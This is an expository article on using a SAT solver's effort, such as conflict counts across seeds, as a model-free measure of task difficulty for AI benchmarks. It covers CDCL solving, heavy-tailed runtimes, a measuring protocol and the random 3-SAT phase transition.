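# Solver effort as a measure of task difficulty for AI evaluations

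## Task difficulty and the case for measuring it with a solver

Solver effort is the amount of work a conventional computer program does to solve a problem. Several groups that test AI systems use it to measure how difficult a problem is, usually as part of a benchmark. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models (today mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots). For each instance, such as a particular Sudoku grid or logical formula, the researcher runs a fixed solver, which is one program always used in the same version and with the same settings. The researcher records how much searching the solver does before it finds the answer and uses that count as the instance's difficulty.

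The procedure takes little compute and needs no AI model, but it is harder to show that solver effort is related at all to how well an AI model will do on the same task.

### What difficulty values are for

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that an AI model got right, which depends on the tasks in the set. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give the example of two AI models that do equally well on easy questions, while one does much better on hard questions. The two nearly tie on a benchmark of mostly easy questions, but a benchmark with more hard ones shows a clear gap. Both scores are correct, but interpreting them requires knowing how difficult the questions are. Sun and colleagues placed the questions of 25 popular benchmarks on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each set was from an even spread. For ten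 of the benchmarks, evening out the spread would require moving the questions by an average of at least 0.1. An uneven spread is fine if it matches the difficulties the tester cares about. If the tester hasn't specified these, the ranking favours whichever AI model is good at the overrepresented difficulties.

Difficulty values also help in choosing tasks. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had no questions in a stretch covering at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. In AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the five widest gaps add up to about half the scale. An AI model can improve a lot inside such a gap while its score hardly changes. Sun and colleagues prove that if the improvement covers a range no wider than the widest gap, then in the worst case no statistical test on the results detects it better than chance, however often the tester repeats the runs. A tester who knows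 the difficulties can write tasks to fill the gap, or pick tasks that suit the AI model being tested. According to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), a task gives the most information when its difficulty is close to the AI model's ability. In the usual logistic formula, that information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 for a task with even odds and less than 0.05 for a task the AI model solves 95% of the time.

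Benchmarks also have to be replaced when they become saturated, which means that the top AI models' scores lie too close together to tell the models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated. Testers then bring in harder tasks and need some way to relate scores on the new set to scores on the old one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026). It rates an AI model by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. With the enlarged suite, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and random noise, and thinks the new tasks probably come from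 a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

### Where difficulty values come from

Difficulty values often come from AI models' own results. Evaluators run a number of models on every task and treat a task as difficult if many fail it, usually with a correction for how capable the failing models are (item response theory, a method from educational testing, does this). With enough models, the values are extremely repeatable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) takes the results of 1,000 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions, splits the models at random into two groups of 500 and estimates the difficulties separately for each group. The two sets of values correlate at 0.99. But few benchmarks have results from a thousand models. Sun and colleagues used 12 for most of their benchmarks (their checks suggest that 12 sufficed), and *Joint Estimation of Abilities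 and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that precision depends primarily on which models have answered, and that models can be in short supply. The problem is worst for new and difficult benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who placed 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, think their difficulty values for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high, because hardly any model does well on them. If every model fails a task, the results give little more than a lower bound on its difficulty.

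METR takes its difficulty values from people instead. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had skilled professionals attempt most of METR's 170 software and research tasks, and took the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. This took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours, or about 15 hours per task, and the researchers still had to estimate the times for 21 tasks. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), called timing people "super expensive". The problem is worst for long tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that should take a person eight hours or more. On its web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks.

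If a conventional program can solve the task, it can also supply the values. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, ran the solver Z3 32 times on each of 1,000 logic puzzles and used the average number of contradictions it encountered as one of two measures of complexity. *SATQuest* (2025) similarly uses the number of guesses a solver makes to measure the difficulty of logical formulas. Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues (2026), in *CombEval*, time a solver on counting problems and find that its running time depends strongly on the number of items and constraints. Outside AI testing, *Evaluating SAT Solver Metrics as Predictors of Human-Perceived Nonogram Difficulty* (2026) compares a solver's counts with how difficult people find nonograms, a kind of picture puzzle.

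A difficulty value is model-free if one can compute it without running any of the AI models under evaluation. The main advantage of such a value is that it avoids circularity. If a task counts as difficult because AI models fail it, then the finding that AI models fail difficult tasks is close to true by definition. Grading the tasks with one group of AI models and testing another helps only partly, since AI models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks; Kwa and colleagues put the average correlation at about 0.73. Human times are also model-free, but people have to be paid for the hours they spend on the tasks, and a solver does not. A researcher can generate ten thousand small puzzles, run the solver on them overnight and keep a set with an even spread of effort to use in testing future AI models.

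However, solver effort is a severely restricted measure because it applies only to tasks that can be written in a solver's input language. One of METR's tasks is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and there is no obvious way to write that as input for a puzzle solver.

### Constraint satisfaction and SAT

Many of the tasks that do fit are constraint satisfaction problems. Such a problem consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and constraints on which values can go together. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. In the puzzles of Lin and colleagues, for example, a few houses stand in a row, and each has an occupant with a name, a favourite drink and a hobby. The variables are the open slots, such as the name in house 1 or the drink in house 3. One constraint requires all the names to be different, and every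 clue adds another, for instance that Arnold does not live in the first house or that Eric's favourite drink is milk.

SAT, short for satisfiability, is constraint satisfaction with variables that can only be true or false. In the standard form, a formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", so it holds if at least one of its parts is true. *Searching, Simplifying, Proving*, a tutorial on SAT solving (Biere, 2018), uses the example of a dress code with three rules: no tie without a shirt, at least one of the two, and not both. Written as clauses, these are (not tie or shirt), (tie or shirt) and (not tie or not shirt). A shirt without a tie satisfies all three, so the formula is satisfiable, which is also shortened to SAT. A formula that no assignment can make true is unsatisfiable, or UNSAT.

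Any problem whose solutions are quick to check, including Sudoku and house puzzles, can be written as a SAT formula, so a single solver can grade very different puzzles. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. But *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around 2000 that improved solvers by orders of magnitude, and engineers now use them routinely. Solvers can handle many formulas with tens of thousands of variables, yet they get stuck on some that are far smaller. The size of a formula is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to solve, and the obvious way to measure that work is to run a solver.

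### How a CDCL solver works

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which builds up an assignment step by step. The solver first looks for a clause in which all parts but one are false, and sets the remaining part to true. *Too much information* (2022) explains that the solver repeats this step, called unit propagation, until no such clause is left. If some variables still have no value, the solver picks one by a rule of thumb and guesses its value, which is called a decision. If propagation then makes every part of a clause false, the solver has reached a conflict. It works out which earlier choices led to the conflict, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, and jumps back to an earlier point in the search. It returns SAT once every variable has a value and no clause is false, and UNSAT once it reaches a conflict that does not depend on any guess.

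A formula with two variables is enough to show all of this. The formula with the clauses (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y) and (not x or not y) is UNSAT because each clause rules out a different one of the four possible assignments. Suppose the solver starts by guessing that x is false.

| Step | What the solver does | Decisions so far | Conflicts so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Finds nothing to propagate and guesses x = false | 1 | 0 |
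| 2 | Derives y = true from (x or y) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Finds that (x or not y) now fails | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Learns the clause (x) and takes back the guess | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Derives x = true from the learned clause, then y = true from (not x or y) | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Finds that (not x or not y) fails with no guess left to take back, and answers UNSAT | 1 | 2 |

The learned clause comes from combining two clauses, (x or y) and (x or not y). If x is false, the first requires y to be true and the second requires y to be false, so x must be true. Logicians call this way of combining clauses resolution.

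The total is one decision and two conflicts, which shows that conflicts can outnumber decisions. *A Deep Dive into Conflict Generating Decisions* (2021) defines the ratio of conflicts to decisions as the global learning rate, which is 2 here. Whether to count the final contradiction as a conflict is a matter of convention. The procedure in *Integrating Conflict Driven Clause Learning to Local Search* (2009) counts it, because the solver increments the conflict counter before checking whether it has refuted the formula.

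Any other first guess gives the same total, because the four clauses are symmetrical. For most formulas, the total depends on which guess the solver is programmed to make first. For example, dropping the clause (x or not y) and reading x as "tie" and y as "shirt" gives Biere's dress code. A solver that first guesses "no tie" derives "shirt" and finishes with no conflicts. A solver that first guesses "tie" also derives "shirt", breaks the rule against wearing both, and learns "no tie" before finishing, with one conflict.

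### The argument in five premises

A conflict is a dead end, and dead ends are plausibly part of what makes a puzzle difficult for anyone. Lin and colleagues observe that puzzles with zero conflicts typically yield to simple forward deduction, while puzzles with more of them require extensive backtracking. If people and AI models also have to try something, fail and back up, then a solver's failures should carry some information about theirs. To get from there to a usable difficulty scale, one needs five premises:

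1. One can measure solver effort as a single, repeatable number for each instance.
2. The number reflects the task and not just the solver that happened to produce it.
3. The number is stable: it survives a change of run, solver, encoding (the way one translates the puzzle into clauses) or year, or at least the order of the instances does.
4. The number puts tasks in the order in which people and AI models find them difficult.
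5. The relation is regular enough to calibrate a scale, so that one can predict from the effort on a task how likely a given AI model is to solve it.

The dress code shows that repeatability is not automatic, and averaging over 32 runs is one way to achieve it. Ten CDCL solvers could agree because they all search in the same way, so agreement between solvers doesn't prove that the number is a property of the task. Verma (2026) relies on conflict counts in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* but describes them as a solver-specific proxy, distinct from the length of the shortest proof.

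Not every use needs all five premises. Sorting puzzles into easy, medium and hard doesn't require calibration, as long as the order is right. Calibration is needed to convert scores on an old benchmark into scores on a new one, and it requires the strongest evidence.

### Validity and stability

Construct validity is how well a number measures what it is claimed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from machine learning and language processing conferences, gives intelligence as an example. A high score on a test with good construct validity indicates some sort of intelligence, while the same score on a test without it may mean nothing. Stability is a separate property, and a difficulty measure can have either without the other.

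In Verma's experiment, solver effort was a stable measure of difficulty but not a valid one for the AI models tested, because it did not predict which formulas they would get wrong. The experiment compares two families of UNSAT formulas with similar sizes and nearly the same number of clauses per variable. The solver Glucose ran into more conflicts on one family at every size, about 51 times as many on average at the largest, and five other solvers also found that family harder at the larger sizes. Verma then asked three AI models whether each formula was satisfiable. One was 20 percentage points more accurate on the family that is easy for solvers, another was 17 points more accurate on it, and the third was 32 points less accurate. Pooled across the models, the difference was 1.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This evidence is limited, because Verma tested only three models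 and gave them the smaller formulas, where the gap in solver effort is narrower.

Human working time has the opposite weakness. It is a fairly valid measure of difficulty, but its values depend heavily on who is timed. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the success rate of AI models falls steadily as human time rises, and the logarithm of human time accounts for roughly 80% of the variation. However, on a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. Because this factor varies so much, the two groups' times could even rank tasks differently. An issue that takes a maintainer ten minutes could take a contractor three hours, while one that takes the maintainer twenty minutes could take the contractor less than two hours.

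## How solver effort is defined and measured

The first premise requires a single, repeatable number for each instance. Even the dress code formula doesn't have one, since its conflict count depends on the solver's first guess. A definition has to name everything the count depends on, so it helps to write solver effort as a function:

E(instance; solver, version, settings, encoding, seed)

The tester wants E to vary with the instance and must decide how to handle the terms after the semicolon. Changing the solver changes the scale. At the largest size in Verma's experiment, the gap between the two families of formulas was about 50-fold for Glucose, compared with a median of 165-fold for the other five solvers. A new version of the solver or a different encoding can also shift the count. The solver's settings include how often it restarts and how much it simplifies the formula before searching.

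The seed is the number that starts the solver's random number generator, which the solver uses, for example, to choose between equally promising guesses. Most solvers repeat a run exactly when given the same seed, so a tester who always uses seed 0 gets a repeatable but arbitrary conflict count. *Actin* (2007) describes a formula that took about 4,100 conflicts with the solver's standard starting values and between 1,995 and 9,126 with random ones. For another formula, listing the contents in a different order doubled the conflicts and tripled the running time.

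Using one seed for all instances doesn't make the comparison fair either. *Architecture and Compilation Co-Design for High-Rate Quantum Product Codes* (2026) timed an SMT solver (roughly, a SAT solver that also handles arithmetic) with five seeds on each of ten instances. On average, the slowest seed took 4.2 times as long as the fastest, and the largest ratio was 11.4. No seed was consistently fast, so a seed that makes one instance look easy may make the next look hard. A tester should therefore vary only the seed, keep the solver, version, settings and encoding fixed, and define an instance's difficulty as a summary of E over many seeds.

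### Seconds, conflicts and other units

Seconds are the obvious unit of solver effort, but a measurement in seconds also depends on the machine. In *Complications for Computational Experiments from Modern Processors*, Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2021) ran the solver CaDiCaL on the same 200 formulas under different conditions, with a limit of 15 minutes per formula. On a laptop processor with a top speed of 4.7 GHz, it solved 191 in a total of 3.8 hours. It solved 176 in 7.2 hours when twelve copies of the solver shared the processor, and 160 in 10 hours when the clock was slowed to 0.5 GHz. Some guides recommend CPU time, which counts only the time the processor spends on the program. This excludes waiting, but the program still uses more CPU time on a slowed processor. Fichte and colleagues consider the advice outdated and prefer elapsed time on a machine that is running nothing else.

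Counts of events inside the solver are the same on every machine, as long as none of the solver's choices depend on the clock, but different counts measure different things.

| Unit | What it counts | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicts | Contradictions reached | One conflict takes more work in a large formula than in a small one |
| Decisions | Guesses | A large, easy formula can need many guesses that all turn out well |
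| Propagations | Values derived from the clauses | The count grows with the size of the formula, even without any dead ends |
| Search nodes | Partial assignments visited | Solvers differ in what they count as a node |
| Memory accesses | Reads and writes of data | Few solvers report them |

Of these units, the number of memory accesses comes closest to a machine-independent measure of time. *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver* (2018) uses it with Donald Knuth's solver SAT13, for which 100 billion accesses take about 250 seconds.

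Conflicts are the most common choice, and one reason is theoretical. A CDCL solver derives its learned clauses by resolution, so on an UNSAT formula the conflicts correspond roughly to stages of a proof. In practice, conflicts and propagations may be nearly interchangeable. *Decomposing Hard SAT Instances with Metaheuristic Optimization* (2023) used estimates of solver workload to guide a search for good ways to split a hard formula. It compared conflicts, propagations and seconds as units of workload, over 20 runs each with two solvers. Conflicts and propagations led to equally good splits, while seconds did slightly worse than propagations (p = 0.043). The comparison used a single formula, so it is weak evidence for formulas in general.

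Simplification is a bigger problem for comparing counts. Some solvers rewrite the formula extensively before and during the search, and if the rewriting alone solves it, the conflict count is zero no matter how much work the rewriting took. For this reason, *Evaluating SAT Solver Metrics as Predictors of Human-Perceived Nonogram Difficulty* takes its counts from MiniSat, an older solver that simplifies very little and whose counts therefore mostly reflect the search.

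### Heavy-tailed running times

To test how much the seed can affect effort, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) solved the same instance 10,000 times in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. Their main test problem was quasigroup completion, which resembles Sudoku without the boxes. The solver gets a partly filled grid, for example 11 by 11, and must complete it with 11 symbols so that each occurs once in every row and column. Gomes and colleagues made backtracking solvers, most of which did not learn clauses, pick at random whenever several guesses looked equally good. They measured effort in backtracks, the number of times the solver had to undo a guess.

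On an 11 by 11 grid with 30% of the cells filled in, half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% were still unfinished after a million.

With a bell curve, extreme values become rare extremely fast. Here they became rare slowly, following a power law. For large x, the chance that a run takes more than x backtracks was approximately

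P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α, the tail exponent, describes how fast the tail shrinks. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed if α is less than 2. The variance is then infinite, and if α is at most 1, so is the mean. Gomes and colleagues estimated α from the longest 30% or so of the runs on each instance and got values from 0.10 for a register allocation problem (part of compiling a program) to 0.67 for a logistics planning problem. The 11 by 11 grid had an exponent of 0.47. The exponent also depends on the solver: on the same logistics problem it was 0.36 for Satz and 0.67 for Relsat, which learns from its dead ends.

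These exponents explain why a sample mean may never settle. With an exponent of 0.47, runs that are ten times as long are only about three times as rare. Runs of 10,000 to 100,000 backtracks therefore add over three times as much to the average as runs of 1,000 to 10,000, and the next range up adds over three times as much again. A tester who does ten times as many runs should expect an average about 14 times as high. The true mean is finite, because a solver can't backtrack forever on a finite problem, but the limit is so high that runs generally don't reach it. In the experiment, the average for the 11 by 11 grid kept jumping around as the runs accumulated, while the median quickly settled at 1.

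The intuitive explanation Gomes and colleagues suggest is that many problems have a few critical variables, and once these have the right values, the rest are easy to set. If the solver chooses these values well early on, it finishes almost at once. If it makes a bad choice early on, it can spend an exponentially long time trying values for the other variables in a part of the search space that contains no solution.

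Restarting the solver early removes the heavy tail. Suppose it restarts with a new seed after every c backtracks, and each attempt has a probability p of finishing within that limit. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. For the logistics problem with c = 16, p was only 0.9%, so the expected total is about 111 attempts of 16 backtracks, or 1,780 backtracks. The measured average was 1,861. With c = 128,000, the average was 307,550. Changing this one setting changed the average effort on the same instance by a factor of 165, which is a good reason to publish a solver's settings along with its name.

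Modern CDCL solvers restart up to hundreds of times a second, but they keep their learned clauses and the information they use to choose the next guess. Their attempts therefore aren't independent, so the calculation above doesn't apply, and their running times still vary considerably. In *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL*, Zhang, Chen and Cai (2024) ran Kissat-MAB, which won the main track of the 2021 SAT Competition, 100 times on each of 272 formulas, with a random initial order of variables each time. For the satisfiable formulas, the standard deviation of the running time was on average 72% of the mean. At that level of variation, an average over 32 runs, as Lin and colleagues used for their logic puzzles, has a standard error of about 13% of the mean, which is enough to separate puzzles that differ by a factor of two, provided the tail isn't heavy.

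### Mean and median can disagree

The table lists invented conflict counts for five runs on each of two instances, A and B. The last column gives the geometric mean, which is the average of the counts' logarithms, converted back to conflicts.

| Instance | Conflicts in five runs | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20, 30, 40, 50, 9,860 | 2,000 | 40 | 103 |
| B | 300, 400, 500, 600, 700 | 500 | 500 | 479 |

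A is four times as hard as B by the mean, but B is more than twelve times as hard as A by the median. A ranks as harder by the mean only because of one run, without which its mean would be 35. The mean is the right figure for someone who pays for the computing time, because the bill includes the long runs. The median is usually better for a difficulty scale, since it describes a typical run and one more run is unlikely to change it much.

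Median and mean runtimes can also rank real instances in opposite orders. Hurley and O'Sullivan, in *Statistical Regimes and Runtime Prediction*, ran MiniSat 100 times on each of 1,676 industrial formulas, with a limit of one hour per run. One formula from a planning contest had a median of 235 seconds and a mean of 276. Another, whose file name begins with "shuffling", had a median of only 6 seconds but a mean of 1,456, about five times the first formula's mean.

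The second formula's figures imply that the faster half of the runs took about six seconds or less, while the slower half took at least 48 minutes on average. No single number describes such an instance well. The median alone would make the formula look easy, so it should be reported with a measure of spread.

### Runs that reach the limit

Some runs might take a century to finish, so testers set a limit. If a run reaches it, they know only that the effort required is greater than the limit. Statisticians call such a result censored. Dropping censored runs removes the hardest cases, and recording them at the limit, as Hurley and O'Sullivan did, makes the mean too low.

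A common compromise is a penalised average. The annual SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average running time with every unsolved instance counted at twice the time limit. The main track's limit is 5,000 seconds, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, so a failure counts as 10,000. PAR-2 works for comparing solvers under the same limit and penalty, but as a measure of one instance's difficulty, it depends mostly on the penalty. If nine runs take 100 seconds each and a tenth run reaches the limit, the PAR-2 score is 1,090 seconds. With a penalty of ten times the limit, the same instance would score 5,090.

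The median is 100 seconds in both cases. It doesn't depend on the penalty as long as fewer than half of the runs reach the limit. Otherwise, it gives only a lower bound, and very different instances tie. For example, two of Hurley and O'Sullivan's formulas have a median at the one-hour limit, but the fastest run took 5.6 seconds on one and over 20 minutes on the other.

A limit in seconds makes the results depend on the machine's speed, even if the tester records conflicts, because a slower machine gets through fewer conflicts before time runs out. It is safer to set the limit in conflicts.

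### Satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances

On a satisfiable formula, the solver can stop as soon as it finds one assignment that works, and lucky guesses may lead straight to it. On an unsatisfiable formula, it has to rule out every possible assignment, which amounts to completing a proof. Whatever the random seed, this takes at least as much work as the shortest proof requires.

The initial order affects solving time much more on satisfiable formulas than on unsatisfiable ones. Zhang and colleagues found that on a third of the satisfiable formulas, at least one of the 100 initial orders made Kissat-MAB 32 or more times faster than its standard order. On most unsatisfiable formulas, even the best and worst orders changed the time by less than a factor of four. The standard deviation was 27% of the mean for unsatisfiable formulas and 72% for satisfiable ones. Gomes and colleagues likewise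 found heavy tails on most of the larger solvable instances and on none of the unsolvable ones.

This tendency has exceptions. In Hurley and O'Sullivan's data, a formula with "unsat" in its file name took MiniSat from 8 seconds to more than an hour.

Mixing satisfiable and UNSAT formulas can also create a false link between solver effort and AI models' failures. The satisfiable formulas in Verma's test caused few or no conflicts, and two of the three models classified at least 92% of them correctly but did much worse on most of the UNSAT families. If Verma had pooled the formulas, low effort would have correlated with correct answers even if the models just tended to answer "satisfiable". Verma therefore calculated the correlation on the UNSAT formulas alone.

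Sudoku and house puzzles always have a solution, so they belong to the kind of problem where solver effort varies more from seed to seed. If the solution is unique, a tester can turn the puzzle into an UNSAT formula by adding a clause that forbids that solution. The solver must then prove that no other solution exists. This is a different task from finding the solution, but the effort it takes is likely to vary less.

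### A measuring protocol

Solver effort can be made repeatable, then, but only as a summary of many runs under published conditions. The following procedure covers the problems above:

1. Fix the solver and publish its name, version and settings, along with the program that translates tasks into clauses. Publish the compiled solver too. Fichte and colleagues point out that compiled programs mostly keep working for decades, even when newer systems can no longer compile the source code.
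2. Run every instance with at least 20 seeds. If the solver doesn't accept a seed, rename the variables at random and shuffle the clauses, which leaves the problem itself unchanged. With 20 runs, the true median lies between the 6th and 15th smallest counts about 96% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution.
3. Report the median number of conflicts with the quartiles, and keep satisfiable and UNSAT instances in separate tables. If seconds are needed as well, measure them on an otherwise idle machine with a fixed clock speed. Fichte and colleagues say that differences of 30% or more are common on machines with other work to do.
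4. Take logarithms before comparing or plotting instances, since effort ranges over several orders of magnitude. Use log(1 + conflicts), because easy puzzles often have zero conflicts and zero has no logarithm.
5. State the cutoff, use the same one for every instance, and give the number of runs that reached it. If half or more of an instance's runs did, report its difficulty as "above the cutoff" and not as a number.

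## Phase transitions and where hard instances are found

The protocol above takes at least 20 solver runs per instance, but for random formulas, a tester can roughly locate the hard instances just by counting clauses. If hard instances cluster in a place that depends only on the formulas, that would also support the second premise, that solver effort reflects the task and not just the solver.

### Random 3-SAT and its threshold

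To draw a random 3-SAT clause, one picks three different variables at random, negates each with probability one half, and joins them with "or". A formula with n variables and m such clauses has a clause density of d = m/n, so 100 variables and 300 clauses give a density of 3. Random k-SAT uses k variables per clause instead of three.

Almost every large formula is satisfiable at low densities, and almost none is at high densities. *Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas* (1992) reports that as the number of variables grows, the satisfiable share rises at densities below 4.2 and falls at densities above 4.2. The change looks more sudden as the formulas get larger. Researchers call it a phase transition, by analogy with freezing water, and the density where it happens the satisfiability threshold. Large experiments, such as those in *Experimental results on the crossover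 point in random 3-SAT* (Crawford and Auton, 1996), put the threshold at about 4.26.

It took until 2026 to prove that there is a fixed threshold, as Gamarnik (2026) recounts in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*. Friedgut had shown that the switch is sharp for every k, but its location could still have drifted as the formulas grew. *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) ruled this out for sufficiently long clauses. Carenini then proved the conjecture for every k from 3 upwards, and an internal OpenAI model found a different proof shortly afterwards.

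The exact location of the 3-SAT threshold is still unproved. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, cites an older proof that it is at least 3.52. A month later, Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, lowered the upper bound to 4.26678429403, which matches a value physicists had predicted by a non-rigorous method. Ding and his co-authors proved that the same method's prediction is exact for large k, so 4.267 is very probably right for 3-SAT.

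### An upper bound from counting solutions

A much shorter calculation gives an upper bound of 5.19. A given assignment makes each of a random clause's three parts false with probability 1/2. It therefore breaks the clause with probability 1/8 and satisfies it with probability 7/8. The clauses are independent, so the assignment satisfies all m of them with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

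E = 2^n · (7/8)^m = (2 · (7/8)^d)^n

Every satisfiable formula has at least one solution, so the share of satisfiable formulas can't be larger than the average number of solutions (this is a case of Markov's inequality). If 2 · (7/8)^d is less than 1, E shrinks to zero as n grows, and almost every large formula is UNSAT. That is the case when

d > ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19

The true threshold is lower because solutions occur in large groups. If 20 variables in a solution can be flipped in any combination without violating a clause, the formula has about a million other solutions. A few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions can keep the average high even when most formulas have none, just as one long run can dominate an instance's mean effort. At a density of 4.5, random formulas with 1,000 variables have about 10^40 solutions on average, yet almost all of them are UNSAT.

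Counting fewer solutions improves the bound. Ding and colleagues mention a version that counts only "locally maximal" solutions, in which no false variable can become true without breaking a clause. Every satisfiable formula has at least one, because switching variables to true in any solution until no more can be switched without breaking a clause produces one. Markov's inequality therefore still applies, but the average count is smaller and drops below 1 at a lower density. For long clauses, even counting all solutions gives a nearly exact bound. With k = 10, that bound is 709.44, and the predicted threshold is about 708.92.

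### The easy-hard-easy curve

Solver effort tends to peak at the threshold. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, first showed this for several problems at once. One was the Hamilton circuit problem, which is to find a closed route through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. For each average number of edges per vertex, they ran a backtracking program on 20 random graphs. The program finished quickly on graphs with few edges, where it soon ran out of possible routes, and on graphs with many edges, where almost any choice led to a circuit. Effort rose sharply between the two, at the point where the chance of a circuit drops to almost zero. Some runs hit the limit on the number of steps, so the averages understate the peak.

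They found similar peaks for graph colouring, SAT and the travelling salesman problem, and conjectured that every NP-complete problem has one. NP-complete problems are a large family that includes SAT, and any of them can be translated into any other. The evidence was weak in places. For colouring, they based each estimate of the chance of a solution on about five graphs, and they made none inside the transition because that required too much computation. Random SAT formulas with long clauses were easy, and the researchers could make hard ones only by translating colouring problems.

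In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992), Mitchell, Selman and Levesque showed that random formulas can be hard if drawn from the right distribution. They gave every clause three variables, varied the density (the ratio of clauses to variables) and ran a Davis–Putnam procedure, an ancestor of CDCL that guesses, propagates and backtracks but doesn't learn clauses. The median effort was low at low densities, peaked at about 4.3 and then fell, a pattern researchers call the easy-hard-easy curve.

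The peak in difficulty is steep. For *Random 3-SAT*, Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues (2003) tried to test formulas as large as their machines could manage, with a limit of three hours per formula. With GRASP, an early solver that learns clauses, they reached 1,000 variables at a density of 3.5, only 170 at 4.26, and 250 at densities of 6 and above.

### Why formulas near the threshold take so much work

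The usual explanation is that a formula with few clauses has many solutions, so a solver soon finds one, while one with very many clauses produces a contradiction after a few guesses, so every branch of the search is short. Near the threshold there are few solutions or none, but contradictions appear only after many guesses. Cheeseman and colleagues add that there are many near-solutions in this region, which look like solutions until the assignment is almost complete and differ from one another in many variables. The solver nearly completes one, fails, and has to undo most of its work.

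For UNSAT formulas, part of this has been proved. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* points out that a Davis–Putnam procedure can't finish faster than the shortest resolution proof allows. In random 3-SAT above a density of about 5.2, which is to the right of the peak, the shortest proofs are exponentially long, so these formulas still take the procedure exponential time. They get easier as clauses are added because more clauses allow shorter proofs. At high densities, one variant of the procedure takes at most about 2^(an/d) steps, where n is the number of variables, d is the density and a is a constant, so doubling the density halves the exponent. Coarfa and colleagues suggest "easy-hard-less-hard" as a better name for the curve.

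Another explanation relies on the formula's backbone, the set of frozen variables that have the same value in every solution. If the solver guesses one of them wrong, it gets trapped in a part of the search without solutions. Frozen variables also make it more likely that adding a random clause will turn a satisfiable formula UNSAT, which happens only if all three of the clause's variables are frozen at the wrong values. With f frozen variables out of n, the chance of this is (f/2n)^3, which is one in 1,000 if 20% of the variables are frozen and about one in 16 if 80% are. Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues (1999) suggest in *2+P-SAT* that the search takes so much effort because the backbone appears suddenly at the threshold.

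This can't be the whole explanation, because GRASP's running time already grows exponentially at a density of 3.8, where hardly any of a large formula's variables are frozen. The proof that Gamarnik presents shows that, averaged over all clause counts from 0 to 16n, a 3-SAT formula has at most about the cube root of n frozen variables (an UNSAT formula counts as having none). So at any fixed density below the threshold, the share of variables that are frozen approaches zero as n grows.

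A better explanation for these formulas is that the solver creates an unsatisfiable problem as it works. Each guess shortens some clauses from three parts to two, and after a bad guess the remaining mixture of short and long clauses may have no solution. The solver must then prove that no solution exists before it can undo the guess. Coarfa and colleagues cite a proof that some such mixtures take exponentially long to refute, and that one solver therefore needs exponential time at a density of 3.81, where almost every large formula is satisfiable.

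Physicists predict that somewhat below the threshold, the solutions split into clusters, with similar solutions inside each cluster and large differences between clusters. As the density rises, clusters disappear, and the last one vanishes at the threshold. Ding and colleagues call the physicists' derivation "highly non-rigorous", but they proved that it gives the right threshold for large k. *On the Satisfiability Threshold and Clustering of Solutions of Random 3-SAT Formulas* (2007) reports that partial assignments that imply clusters have been proved to exist for k above 8. For 3-SAT, the clusters remain a prediction. None of these theorems covers how long a solver will take, so the link between clusters and solver effort rests on intuition and experiments.

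### Formulas at the same density

The curve shows the median solving time of many formulas at each density, and individual formulas can be far from it. In the GRASP experiments, formulas that took at least ten times as long as the median were most common at a density of about 4.2. The ratio of mean to median time peaked at a density of about 4.0.

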